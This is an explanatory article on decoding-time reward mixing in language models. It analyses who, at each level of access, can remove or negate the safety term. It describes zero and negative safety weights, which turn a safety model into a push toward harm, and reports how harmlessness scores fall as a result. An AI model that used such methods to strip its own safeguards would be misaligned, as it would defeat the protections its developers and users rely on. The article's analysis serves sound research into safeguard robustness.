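# Who can remove the safety term from decoding-time reward mixing, by level of model access

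## How objectives are mixed while a model writes

Decoding-time reward mixing steers a language model while it writes. A developer prepares one component for each objective, say one for helpfulness and one for safety, and code combines their scores before the model chooses each token or reply. A short list of numbers, the weight vector, sets how much each objective counts. To change the balance, someone edits those numbers without retraining or otherwise changing the model. Researchers usually classify the technique as inference-time, test-time or decode-time alignment.

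Safety is one of several terms in the combination. Setting its weight to zero during generation, or leaving out the component that produces it, removes it. Who can do this depends on who holds the scoring models, the weight vector, and the code that combines the scores (the mixing step). The answer therefore differs between a company that keeps all of these on its own servers and one that publishes its model for anyone to download.

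### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Greedy decoding then picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

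In *Course Prereqs*, a primer for students of language-model training, Lambert distinguishes a model's distribution over next tokens from the procedure that picks a token from it. Mixing at decoding time changes the distribution or the procedure without changing any model's parameters.

Software mostly works with log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so software adds the logarithms instead. A probability of 0.70 has a log-probability of about −0.36, and 0.05 has one of about −3.00. At each step, a token's log-probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens. A weighted sum of log-probabilities therefore gives the same mix as the same weighted sum of logits.

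### Reward models, the reference policy and adapters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to turn a model trained only to continue web text into a helpful and careful assistant. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score any reply. The difference between two scores translates into a probability that people would prefer one reply to the other. Only differences carry information, as Lambert notes, so adding five to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

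Developers can train separate reward models on separate judgements. For example, the training method Safe RLHF uses a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to decoding.

Training then pushes the language model toward replies with high reward. It needs a brake, because a model that optimises a learned score too hard finds text that scores well and reads badly. The usual brake, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, is a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

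maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, R the reward, and π the model in training, called the policy. The reference policy π_ref is the model from which training started. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The larger β is, the closer the tuned model stays to the reference policy and the less it can change to increase reward.

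A model can be tuned without changing all of its parameters. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour when loaded with it. The common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of added weights as about (m + n) × r, where r is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter adds 131,072 weights to the original 16.8 million, or less than one percent. Several adapters can share one base model, and swapping them is quick.

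### Mixing the distributions of tuned models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, introduced the method that most later work builds on or compares itself with, and called it multi-objective decoding. They take one reference policy, tune a separate model from it for each objective, and run the tuned models side by side. In one of their experiments the reference policy was a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B fine-tuned on assistant dialogues, and the three models tuned from it pursued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. At every step each model reads the same prompt and the same text so far and produces its own distribution over next tokens. The mixing step multiplies them:

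p(token) ∝ ∏ p_i(token)^{w_i}

Here p_i is the probability from model i, w_i is that model's weight, and the weights add up to one. The sign ∝ means the two sides are equal after rescaling to make the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of logits, which needs only a line or two of code. The models must share a tokenizer, since the rule combines their scores token by token, but they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models. The safety term here is an entire tuned model, or an adapter if the tuned models share a base.

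The models' probabilities are multiplied rather than averaged because of the KL penalty in training. The policy that maximises reward R_i under this penalty is π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R_i(x, y)/β) / Z_i(x), where Z_i(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives R_i = β log(π_i/π_ref) + β log Z_i, so anyone who has the tuned model and the reference policy can recover the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Lambert calls the reward and the tuned model "views of the same object". If a model is trained on the weighted reward Σ w_i R_i, with the same reference policy and β, its optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(Σ w_i R_i/β). Substituting the recovered rewards turns this into π_ref^{1 − Σ w_i} · ∏ π_i^{w_i}. When the weights sum to one, the reference policy cancels, leaving ∏ π_i^{w_i}, the weighted product of the tuned models.

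The derivation is exact for whole replies from perfectly tuned models, but neither condition holds in practice. Computing the correct probability for the next token would require a sum over every possible continuation, which is infeasible, so Shi and colleagues apply the product at each token and search greedily. They list degraded performance from this shortcut among the method's limitations. For imperfectly tuned models, they prove that the loss grows at most in proportion to the largest gap in log-probability between a tuned model and its ideal version.

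To see what the weights do, suppose that only three continuations matter at some step, complying with a request, hedging and refusing, and that each is a single token. A helpful model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and a safety model gives them 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. With equal weights, the mixing step multiplies each continuation's two probabilities and takes the square root. This gives √(0.70 × 0.05) = 0.187 for complying, √(0.20 × 0.25) = 0.224 for hedging and √(0.10 × 0.70) = 0.265 for refusing. Dividing each by their sum, 0.675, gives the second row below.

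| Weights (helpful, safety) | Comply | Hedge | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| (1, 0) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the safety model has a weight of zero. Its probabilities are all raised to that power, so each becomes one, and the result is exactly the helpful model. The output is the same as if the safety model had never been loaded.

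The probabilities shift gradually as the helpful weight rises, but the text can change abruptly. Under greedy decoding, the output in this example is a refusal until the helpful weight reaches about 0.58, and compliance from there on. Hedging is never the most likely output. Multiplying the distributions also gives less probability than averaging would to any token that one model rates as very unlikely. With equal weights, averaging would give compliance a probability of 0.375, compared with 0.28 for the product.

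A similar method, Rewarded Soups, averages the tuned models' parameters instead of their outputs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) groups the two methods together because both require the developer to train once per objective, rather than once for every balance a user might want. Shi and colleagues report 12.8% more overall reward from mixing outputs than from merging parameters when three objectives were weighted equally. However, mixing outputs requires running every model at every step, while merging leaves only one model to run.

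### Adding reward scores to a base model's logits

An objective may exist only as a reward model, with no language model tuned for it. The developer can then keep a single base model frozen and let the reward shift its logits. Chittepu and colleagues write the score of each candidate token as its log-probability under the reference policy plus w times the reward, which in probabilities is

p(token) ∝ p_ref(token) · exp(w · r(text so far, token))

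With several objectives, w · r becomes the weighted sum Σ w_i r_i. Suppose the base model in the example gives the helpful distribution, with probabilities of 0.70 for complying, 0.20 for hedging and 0.10 for refusing, and a safety reward model scores these responses −1, 0 and +1. A safety weight of 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, and a weight of 2 changes them to about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71. A weight of 0 gives back the base model, including any caution trained into its parameters.

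Scoring a half-written sentence is difficult because ordinary reward models learn from complete replies. Xie and colleagues describe three workarounds, each with a drawback. Scoring fragments directly is inaccurate, writing out a full continuation for every candidate is slow, and training an extra model to predict the eventual reward complicates the pipeline. They favour an autoregressive reward model, a language model whose log-probabilities serve as the reward, so it can score every possible next token in one pass. It can be much smaller than the model it steers. In one of their set-ups, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guides a frozen model of 65 billion parameters.

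With a reward of this kind, the formula becomes the product rule again, except that the base model is always included. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) make this connection explicit in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. They score each component, using either a language model's log-probability or a reward model's output, and take the softmax of the weighted sum. Statisticians call this a logarithmic opinion pool. It therefore makes little mathematical difference whether safety is added as a tuned model or as a reward model.

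How someone removes the safety term depends on how the developer packages it. GenARM, an earlier system that Xie and colleagues use as a baseline, has one reward model per objective, so leaving safety out can mean not loading a file. UniARM has a single reward model for all objectives, which takes the weight vector as an input. It has no separate safety file, so removing the safety term means setting its weight in the vector to zero.

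### Ranking finished candidates

A system can also mix objectives after the model has finished writing. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines best-of-N sampling as generating N replies from the reference policy and selecting the one with the highest reward predicted by a reward model. With several objectives, the selection uses the weighted sum of their rewards. A softer variant, which Wang and colleagues extend to pools of several models, draws one of the replies at random with probabilities given by the softmax of their scores. As the number of replies grows, the distribution of its output approaches the one that the reward-guided formula would give over whole replies.

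Ranking requires much less access to the model than token-level mixing does. It needs a way to draw samples and a reward model that reads text, but no logits. However, the ranker can only choose among replies the model has written. If a helpful model refuses a certain request 10% of the time, four samples contain at least one refusal in 34% of cases and sixteen samples in 81%. A larger pool also raises the chance of reward hacking, in which the winning reply exploits an error in the reward model.

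Computation is the other constraint. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found that scoring a pool of candidates with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much computation as generating the pool. They replace the reward model with a ranker of 1 to 30 million parameters that takes the generator's internal states as input instead of reprocessing the text, so using it requires access to those states. The ranker can also adjust the logits slightly during generation, at steps where the next token is uncertain, but this recovers only part of the gain from ranking a full pool.

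Ranking and token-level mixing differ in block length. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) sample several candidate blocks of tokens, keep the one with the best weighted score, and continue from it. This is token-by-token decoding when each block is one token, and best-of-N when the block is as long as the reply.

These systems also differ in where the weight vector comes from. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), the user specifies it. Chittepu and colleagues set a limit on expected harm and use a small set of calibration prompts to compute the weight on the cost model that meets it. At a weight of zero, their formula reduces to helpfulness alone. In Son and colleagues' method, nobody supplies the weights, because the algorithm recomputes them at every step to favour whichever objective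 is doing worst. Whoever writes the mixing step chooses how the weights are set.

### Safety in the weights or in a separate component

Ordinary safety training spreads the balance between helpfulness and caution across billions of parameters, mixed with everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate part that a user could remove. Decoding-time mixing moves some or all of that balance into something separate. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) classifies alignment methods by where this "alignment specification" is located, meaning the set of scoring components and their weights.

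| Family | Examples | Where the specification sits | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | RLHF, DPO | In the model's parameters, one balance per trained model | Retraining |
| Conditioned | SteerLM | In the parameters, keyed by attributes in the prompt | New attributes in the prompt, within a range fixed by training |
| Scored | Best-of-N, reward-guided decoding | In an external scorer | A different scorer or different weights |
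| Mixed | Multi-objective decoding, Rewarded Soups | In a rule that combines several models | Different weights or models |
| Compared | Swiss-Knife | In pairwise comparisons among candidates | Different weights or adapters |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. SteerLM trains a model to respond to attributes that the user writes into the prompt. In both of these families, changing the specification itself requires retraining. In the other three, the main model stays frozen and the specification is supplied at runtime, so someone can edit it between requests.

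Swiss-Knife is the most literal version of the idea. A small model drafts seven candidate next steps, and three adapters on a shared 7-billion-parameter base score each candidate for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An adapter's score is the average log-ratio between the text's probability with the adapter loaded and its probability under the bare base model, the same quantity that recovers the reward in the derivation above. The system then compares the candidates in a pairwise tournament and samples the next step using the resulting ratings and the adapter scores. Karmakar and colleagues measured 0.05 milliseconds for swapping an adapter, but the system writes only 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 8.08 for multi-objective decoding and 24.5 for the bare model. They present quick reconfiguration as an advantage for operators whose safety requirements keep changing, and it is, but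 removing the safety term is just as quick.

The "Mixed" row covers two methods that differ in who can remove the safety model. Multi-objective decoding keeps that model separate throughout generation. Rewarded Soups merges it into a single set of parameters before generation begins, so a person who receives only the merged file has no separate safety component to leave out, though whoever did the merging can merge again with different mixing weights.

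One product can also combine the families. A provider may add a runtime safety term to a base model that already has safety training in its parameters. Removing the term leaves the model's safety to that training, and how much harmful output it prevents varies a good deal between base models.

### Four levels of access

Either the provider or the user can hold each reward model, tuned model, adapter and weight vector, and either can run the mixing step. Four kinds of access cover most of what providers offer.

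- A closed API is a service that runs the model on the provider's machines and returns only text.
- An API that returns log-probabilities also runs the model on the provider's machines, but sends back the log-probabilities of some candidate tokens along with the text, and may accept a logit bias, a number that the caller asks the server to add to a chosen token's logit.
- Downloadable adapters are adapter files that a provider or a third party publishes and that users load with a matching base model.
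- Open weights are a release in which anyone can download the model's parameters and run them on hardware of their own choosing.

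## What the output is like without the safety term

Without the safety term, the output varies widely depending on the base model and the remaining objectives. A base model trained only to be helpful answers many dangerous requests, while one that already refuses such requests still refuses many of them. In some systems, another objective, such as general answer quality or even humour, happens to make the output more careful.

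Most of the evidence comes from experiments that shift the weights from one objective to another to show how many balances a method can reach. Removing the safety term is the point at one end of that range, where its weight is zero. Researchers rarely set out to measure removal itself, so the evidence is patchy.

### A base model without safety training

The most useful experiment is from Shi and colleagues (2024). Their reference policy was Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with no safety training. They used DPO to tune two models from it on 10,000 pairs of replies from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. One model learned from labels marking the better reply in each pair, and the other from labels marking the safer reply. They tested mixtures of the two models on 200 held-out prompts. They scored the replies for helpfulness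 with the published Beaver reward model and for harmlessness with the published Beaver cost model. Higher scores are better on both scales.

With a weight of 1 on the helpful model and 0 on the safe model, which is equivalent to removing the safety term, the output scored 7.28 for helpfulness and −8.26 for harmlessness. The helpful model was trained on labels that rewarded the more useful answer and did not penalize harm separately, and Alpaca-7B itself did little to avoid harmful answers.

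Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, tested the full range of weights on the same base model, in steps of 0.1. They kept Alpaca-7B frozen and steered it with one reward model for all objectives, as UniARM does. They describe the reply with no weight on harmlessness as helpful but potentially harmful, while the system rejected the request completely when all the weight was on harmlessness. Their main results don't isolate either end of the range because they report hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a method covers across all its weight settings. A method can improve on that measure while its output at zero safety weight gets worse.

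In 2026, *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* still used Alpaca-7B for its safety test. Its plotted helpfulness weights stop at 0.8, so every plotted result still includes the safety term. A model without safety training is a reasonable choice for testing a steering method, because the safety term has the most to correct, but it also makes removing that term look about as harmful as it can.

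### Zero and negative weights

Shi and colleagues' method requires only that the weights add up to one, so they could set the helpful weight above one and the safety weight below zero. In each row below, the helpful weight is one minus the safety weight.

| Safety weight | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.26 | 7.28 |
| −1 | −11.96 | 7.45 |
| −2 | −13.47 | 8.59 |
| −3 | −13.78 | 8.68 |
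| −4 | −14.88 | 7.49 |

Harmlessness falls by 6.62 points over the sweep, and more than half of that drop comes in the first step below zero. Helpfulness rises a little and then falls almost back to where it started.

A negative weight does more than removal because it puts the safety model to work in reverse. If the weights are (1 + k, −k), the score of each token is, up to a constant,

log p_helpful + k · (log p_helpful − log p_safe)

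At k = 0 the bracket disappears and only the helpful model remains. For any larger k, the bracket favours tokens to which the helpful model assigns a higher probability than the safe model does, and penalises those to which it assigns a lower one. In the earlier example, weights of (2, −1) give complying, hedging and refusing probabilities of roughly 0.982, 0.016 and 0.001. The negative weight cuts the chance of refusal to about one in 700, compared with one in ten if the safety term were only removed.

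This change must come from the subtraction, not from the larger weight on the helpful model, because multiplying one model's logits by five under greedy decoding leaves the same token on top. In terms of rewards, the mixture at (2, −1) optimizes for twice the helpfulness reward minus the safety reward, so making a reply less safe raises its score. Shi and colleagues infer that tuning a model for a reward also teaches it the opposite of that reward, so the effect doesn't require training a deliberately harmful model. Rewarded Soups, by contrast, stopped producing meaningful text in their tests once the safety weight reached −2.

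A person needs only the other components to remove the safety term. Giving it a negative weight requires the safety model's scores and a mixing step that accepts negative numbers. A provider that publishes its helpful model and withholds its safety model therefore prevents negative weighting but not removal.

Many later methods exclude negative weights by definition. Lin and colleagues require every weight to be zero or more, and Chittepu and colleagues search only non-negative values for the weight on their cost model. These limits are part of the mathematical setup, and whoever runs the code can edit them. However, Lin and colleagues' reward model might not give sensible results with negative weights, because it was trained only on weights within the permitted range.

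### A base model that already refuses

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) has the cleanest comparison of how the base model affects the output. It tests a decoding method called ARGS, with and without a safety term, on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-7B-v3, a model of the same size with safety training. ARGS adds a reward score to the base model's own score for each token. The safety term is a cost model with a weight of 5, and a reply counts as safe if its total cost stays within a fixed budget.

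| Share of replies rated safe | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 29.5% | 75.9% |
| ARGS without the safety term | 28.2% | 78.5% |
| ARGS with the safety term | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| InferenceGuard with its critic | 91.0% | 100% |

Removing the safety term from ARGS lowers the share of replies within the budget by almost 48 percentage points on Alpaca-7B but only 2.5 on Beaver-7B-v3. The second drop is small partly because the ARGS safety term is weak, and removal can still matter for a model that has had safety training. InferenceGuard, the method the paper proposes, searches over blocks of text and uses a small trained network, the critic, to predict which partial replies will stay within the budget. It keeps every Beaver-7B-v3 reply within the budget (last row), and falling back to the base model alone lowers that share by 24 points.

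That safety term also lowered the average helpfulness score on Beaver-7B-v3 from 6.72 to 2.26. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* attributes the poor scores to very short answers. An operator using this system would have an ordinary commercial reason to switch the term off.

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) report figures for newer base models in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*. In their system, a small safety-tuned model, the "expert", shifts a larger model's token probabilities when the two disagree strongly or persistently. They tested it under six adversarial conditions and used another language model to judge which replies were harmful. The table gives the lowest and highest share of harmful replies across those conditions.

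| Base model | Without the expert | With the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 67–96% | 2–8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0–50% | 0–4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0–26% | 0–8% |

Vicuna has little safety training and depends almost entirely on the expert for safety. The two newer models still avoid many harmful replies without it, but unevenly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced no harmful replies in one condition and harmful replies half the time in another, so a single average would poorly describe what its safety training still prevents. The prompts were designed to overcome refusals, so everyday requests would presumably produce harmful replies less often.

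Removing the expert also has benefits. On FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, Qwen3-8B gave useful replies 60.0% of the time alone and 45.1% with the expert. Vicuna did so 79.2% of the time alone and 65.0% with the expert. Without the expert, accuracy on school-level mathematics problems was 2.7 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and practically the same for Qwen3-8B.

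Shen and colleagues also tested a series of fixed weights for the expert. Near the bottom of the range, reducing the weight further made the output only slightly more helpful, while safety fell faster and faster. If this holds more widely, going from a small safety weight to none is a bad trade even for someone who cares mostly about helpfulness.

There is a weaker hint from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model with safety training. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, a new way of combining objectives beat simple weighting whenever helpfulness was one of the objectives, but did worse when the only objectives were harmlessness and humour. The paper suggests that the base model may already encode harmlessness strongly, which would leave less for the new method to add, but the experiment does not test this explanation. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also try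 to train such caution out of it, although some developers tune their models to resist this.

### Other objectives with some safety of their own

Even with the same base model, removing the safety term can have quite different results depending on which objectives receive its weight. Shi and colleagues scored each of their three LLaMA-2 models, which share a reference policy, on 2,000 prompts.

| All weight on | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
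|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
| Harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |

The safety weight is zero in both the first and last rows, but their harmlessness scores differ by 1.60. Compared with the harmless model, the score falls by 1.17 points when all the weight is on humour and by 2.77 when it is all on helpfulness. A plausible reason is that a joke often replaces a usable answer. Helpfulness conflicts directly with refusing dangerous prompts.

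The same paper mixed three larger, more practical models from the Tülu 2 family. CodeTülu-2-7B specialises in programming, Tülu-2-HH-13B learned from comparisons that include harmlessness, and Tülu-2-Ultra-13B learned from ratings of general answer quality. The paper measured toxicity with Toxigen, a benchmark of hateful language about minority groups, and coding with a separate test.

| Model or weights (code, safety, quality) | Toxigen, lower is better | Coding, higher is better |
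|---|---|---|
| Code model alone | 5 | 41.68 |
| Safety model alone | 0 | 26.2 |
| Quality model alone | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| (0.57, 0.1, 0.33) | 0.63 | 35.37 |
| (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 0.58 | 45.12 |

The quality model produces far less toxic text than the code model, even though safety isn't its stated aim. Some of the difference may come from model size or training method, since the code model is smaller and was trained only on example answers.

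With nearly equal weights, toxicity almost vanishes. With a weight of 0.1 on the safety model, it stays around 0.6. By contrast, a weighted average of the three models' separate scores would be 3.2 for the first of those mixtures and 3.9 for the second. The product rule penalizes tokens that any one model rates as very unlikely, which probably helps. But no run drops the safety model and mixes the other two, so the table does not show how much of the benefit comes from the safety model's 0.1 weight.

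Someone with no interest in harmful text might still lower the safety weight to get better code. Moving from nearly equal weights to (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) more than doubles the score in the coding column. Both experiments date from 2024 and use models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the pattern is more likely than the specific numbers to hold for current systems.

Later multi-objective work could have filled the gap, but the usual way of reporting results leaves out any objective that has no weight. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* includes mixtures of helpfulness and humour with no weight on harmlessness, but its summary scores for those mixtures cover only helpfulness and humour.

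### What the scores measure

A harmlessness score of −8.26 has no natural unit, but the same cost model rated every row of the sweep, so −14.88 is good evidence that the text became worse by that model's standard. The average doesn't show how many of the 200 replies were dangerous, or whether a few were appalling or many were mildly bad. The cost model may also be less reliable at the far end of the sweep, where the text is least like the model's training examples.

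Percentages are easier to read but depend on a threshold and a judge. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* uses the same cost model to guide the search and to classify replies as safe. The 100% for Beaver-7B-v3 therefore means that every reply passed the cost model the search was optimising against. An independent judge might well find some of those replies unsafe. Very short or evasive text can also be classified as safe under such a rule, which makes systems that keep the safety term look better than they are.

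Evaluations can also differ on whether removing the safety term had any effect. Chittepu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on the Alpaca instruction data and used best-of-N sampling, with and without a weight on harm. On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, the Beaver models rated the Llama model's replies as highly harmful when the weight was zero. GPT-4o-mini rated the same system's harmlessness from 1 to 10, and its ratings hardly changed with the weight.

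Chittepu and colleagues blame the second judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, which suggests that it was mostly rating overall quality. This is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did improve as the weight increased in three token-by-token methods. The Beaver scorers also come from the same line of human labels as the reward and cost models that selected the replies, so they may be unusually sensitive to the differences those models produce.

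All of these measurements rate text, but real harm depends on more than that. A small model's confident, wrong answer to a dangerous question can score as badly as a correct one. A more capable model with the same score could do much more damage because its instructions might work. To measure that difference, experts would need to check whether harmful replies are accurate and add anything to what a person could already find, but these experiments relied on automatic ratings.

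## Closed API: the provider holds every component

A closed API gives users the least control of any access level, but they can still remove the safety term in some cases. The same test identifies those cases at every level.

### A test for removal

A user can remove the safety term if at least one of these is true:

- They can run the other components without the provider's mixing step.
- They can set the safety weight to zero through the interface.
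- They can compute the unmixed result from what the server returns.

To run the components themselves, users need copies of the files, such as the helpful model in Shi and colleagues' method. They can set the safety model's weight to zero without technical skill if the interface allows it. To compute the unmixed result, they need numbers, such as log-probabilities, from which they can subtract the safety model's share.

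The test is whether someone can remove the safety term completely. Many things, most obviously rewording the prompt, make a model somewhat less cautious but leave the term in the combination.

### One request, component by component

Suppose a provider runs decoding-time reward mixing behind a chat API, and a tutoring application sends it a student's question. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, illustrates what the application could adjust. This API is not strictly closed, because with some models it returns log-probabilities and accepts a logit bias, but it also offers the ordinary settings of a closed API. The table follows the request through the components in order, though many systems would have either adapters or reward models, not both.

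| Component | What it does | What the caller can change |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Turn the prompt into a logit for every token | The prompt, and which of the provider's models reads it |
| Adapters | Make the base model more helpful or more cautious | Nothing |
| Reward models | Score candidate tokens or replies for each objective | Nothing |
| Weight vector | Sets how much each objective counts | Nothing, unless the provider adds a setting |
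| Mixing step | Combines the scores | Nothing |
| Sampler | Picks a token from the combined distribution | Temperature, top-p and the number of replies |
| Output check | Passes, flags or withholds the text | Sometimes a threshold or a mode |

The sampler has the most settings, but it runs after the mixing step. Temperature, which OpenAI lets callers set between 0 and 2, divides every combined logit by the same number, so it scales the helpful and safety contributions equally. In the earlier example with equal weights, the probabilities of complying, hedging and refusing were 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36. Even an unlimited temperature would only bring each probability to a third, while the helpful model alone complies with a probability of 0.70.

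Top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. In this example, a top-p of 0.5 would leave refusing and hedging as options and drop complying. Lowering top-p can only remove tokens that are already less likely under the mix.

OpenAI also lets callers request up to 128 replies at once. An application could rank them with its own reward model, which amounts to adding a second mixing step after the provider's. The ranking affects which reply the student sees, and if the provider's safety weight is low, a large pool may well contain a reply that is less careful than average. But every reply in the pool comes from a mix that includes the safety term at the weight the provider set.

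A user who receives only text has no components to run elsewhere and can't compute the unmixed result. By asking the same question many times, the user could estimate how often the mix picks each common token, but infinitely many pairs of helpful and safety models would produce the same mix. The user can't tell which pair is real without the safety model's own probabilities. The only remaining option is to set the safety term's weight to zero, and the provider decides whether the interface allows it. The interface could offer this as a numeric setting, a named mode, or a second model name for a version without the safety term.

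### Do commercial APIs expose the weights?

No major commercial API appears to let callers set weights over objectives such as helpfulness and safety, though a smaller host or a private contract might. OpenAI's chat API has many settings, including ones for randomness, repetition, length, reasoning effort and verbosity, but none for the balance between objectives. Google and Cohere offer safety settings that work in other ways. These companies' API guides don't describe decoding-time reward mixing, so it is unclear whether any of them uses it internally.

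A few products have come close. Predibase's *Merging Adapters* describes LoRAX, software for serving many LoRA adapters on one base model. A caller can name several adapters in a request and give each a relative weight, and the server merges them before it writes the reply. This is Rewarded Soups with the weights chosen per request. If one of the adapters were a safety adapter, the caller could leave it out. However, Predibase's examples combine tasks, such as writing database queries and advertising copy, rather than objectives like safety. Whoever runs the LoRAX server also decides which adapters callers can reach. Predibase used the same request format for its own hosted service, but that doesn't show that the service accepted merge weights.

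NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-8B-Chat-SteerLM* (2023) came closer to offering direct control over safety. Its prompt includes a list of attributes, each rated with a whole number from 0 to 4. The standard template sets helpfulness to 4 and toxicity, violence and hate speech to 0, but whoever writes the prompt can change these values. They aren't weights in a mix, but someone who runs the model can use them to request a toxic reply as easily as a helpful one.

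NVIDIA's hosted versions had fewer documented controls. *NVIDIA AI Foundation Endpoints*, LangChain's guide to calling those models from its programming library, lists controls for creativity, complexity and verbosity for an 8-billion-parameter SteerLM model. NVIDIA's *Llama2-70B-SteerLM-Chat* lists the same three for a larger model that the company also hosted. Neither document mentions a control for toxicity or violence.

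Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, sold an API that gave customers access to a model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts or styles. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* explains how customers could turn these features up or down. One example made replies more concise by varying amounts. Before release, Goodfire removed the features associated with harmful content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Its published list of removed features does not mention those that produce refusals, which would be the nearest counterpart to a safety term. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated the API.

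### Gemini's filters

Google's Gemini API probably has the closest deployed equivalent of an adjustable safety weight. According to Google's *Safety settings*, callers can set a separate threshold in each request for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts intended to get past the filters. Classifiers on Google's servers rate how likely the content is to be unsafe and block it if the rating reaches the threshold. The strictest threshold blocks content with a low or higher probability of being unsafe, the loosest blocks only content with a high probability, and callers can turn a filter off.

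For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the filters are off unless the caller turns them on, because Google says the models are already safe enough for most uses. A mixing system with the same policy would set the safety weight to zero by default and rely on the base model's training for safety.

Google's API has a second layer of protection that always blocks certain core harms, such as content that endangers children, whatever thresholds the caller sets. *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google's guide for developers who use its Firebase app platform, also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms covered by protections that nobody outside Google can modify or disable. So some protections against dangerous content remain even if a developer turns off the filter for it, perhaps to generate dialogue for a violent video game. A provider that mixed objectives could similarly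 let callers lower the safety weight only to a set minimum.

A filter is only partly comparable to reward mixing, because it checks text without affecting how it is generated. When a Gemini filter blocks a reply, it deletes the content and gives the model no feedback, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. The caller receives an error or an empty reply. A safety term would have changed the probabilities during decoding, and might have produced a hedged answer or a polite refusal instead. It can also make a borderline reply milder, whereas a filter leaves everything below its threshold unchanged.

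Turning off either one has much the same result, though. The user gets whatever the rest of the system writes.

### OpenAI's moderation setting

OpenAI's chat API has an optional moderation policy, which the developer can set to "score" or "block" separately for the input and output of each request. The moderation model scores text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, including harassment and graphic violence.

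It is doubtful that the server withholds flagged text in "block" mode, despite the name. OpenAI says in its moderation guide that the model still generates normally when a developer requests scores, and tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. The guide does not describe block mode. *OpenAI moderation*, from the documentation for agentgateway, a program that relays requests between applications and model APIs, reports that flagged input still received a reply in both modes when tested on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Those are older models and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since, but a developer who depends on blocking should test it first.

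Even perfect blocking would be an output check rather than a safety term. Moderation scores for a streamed reply arrive only after the model has finished writing it. They can also penalise cautious replies, since a refusal that discusses the harmful request may trigger a flag.

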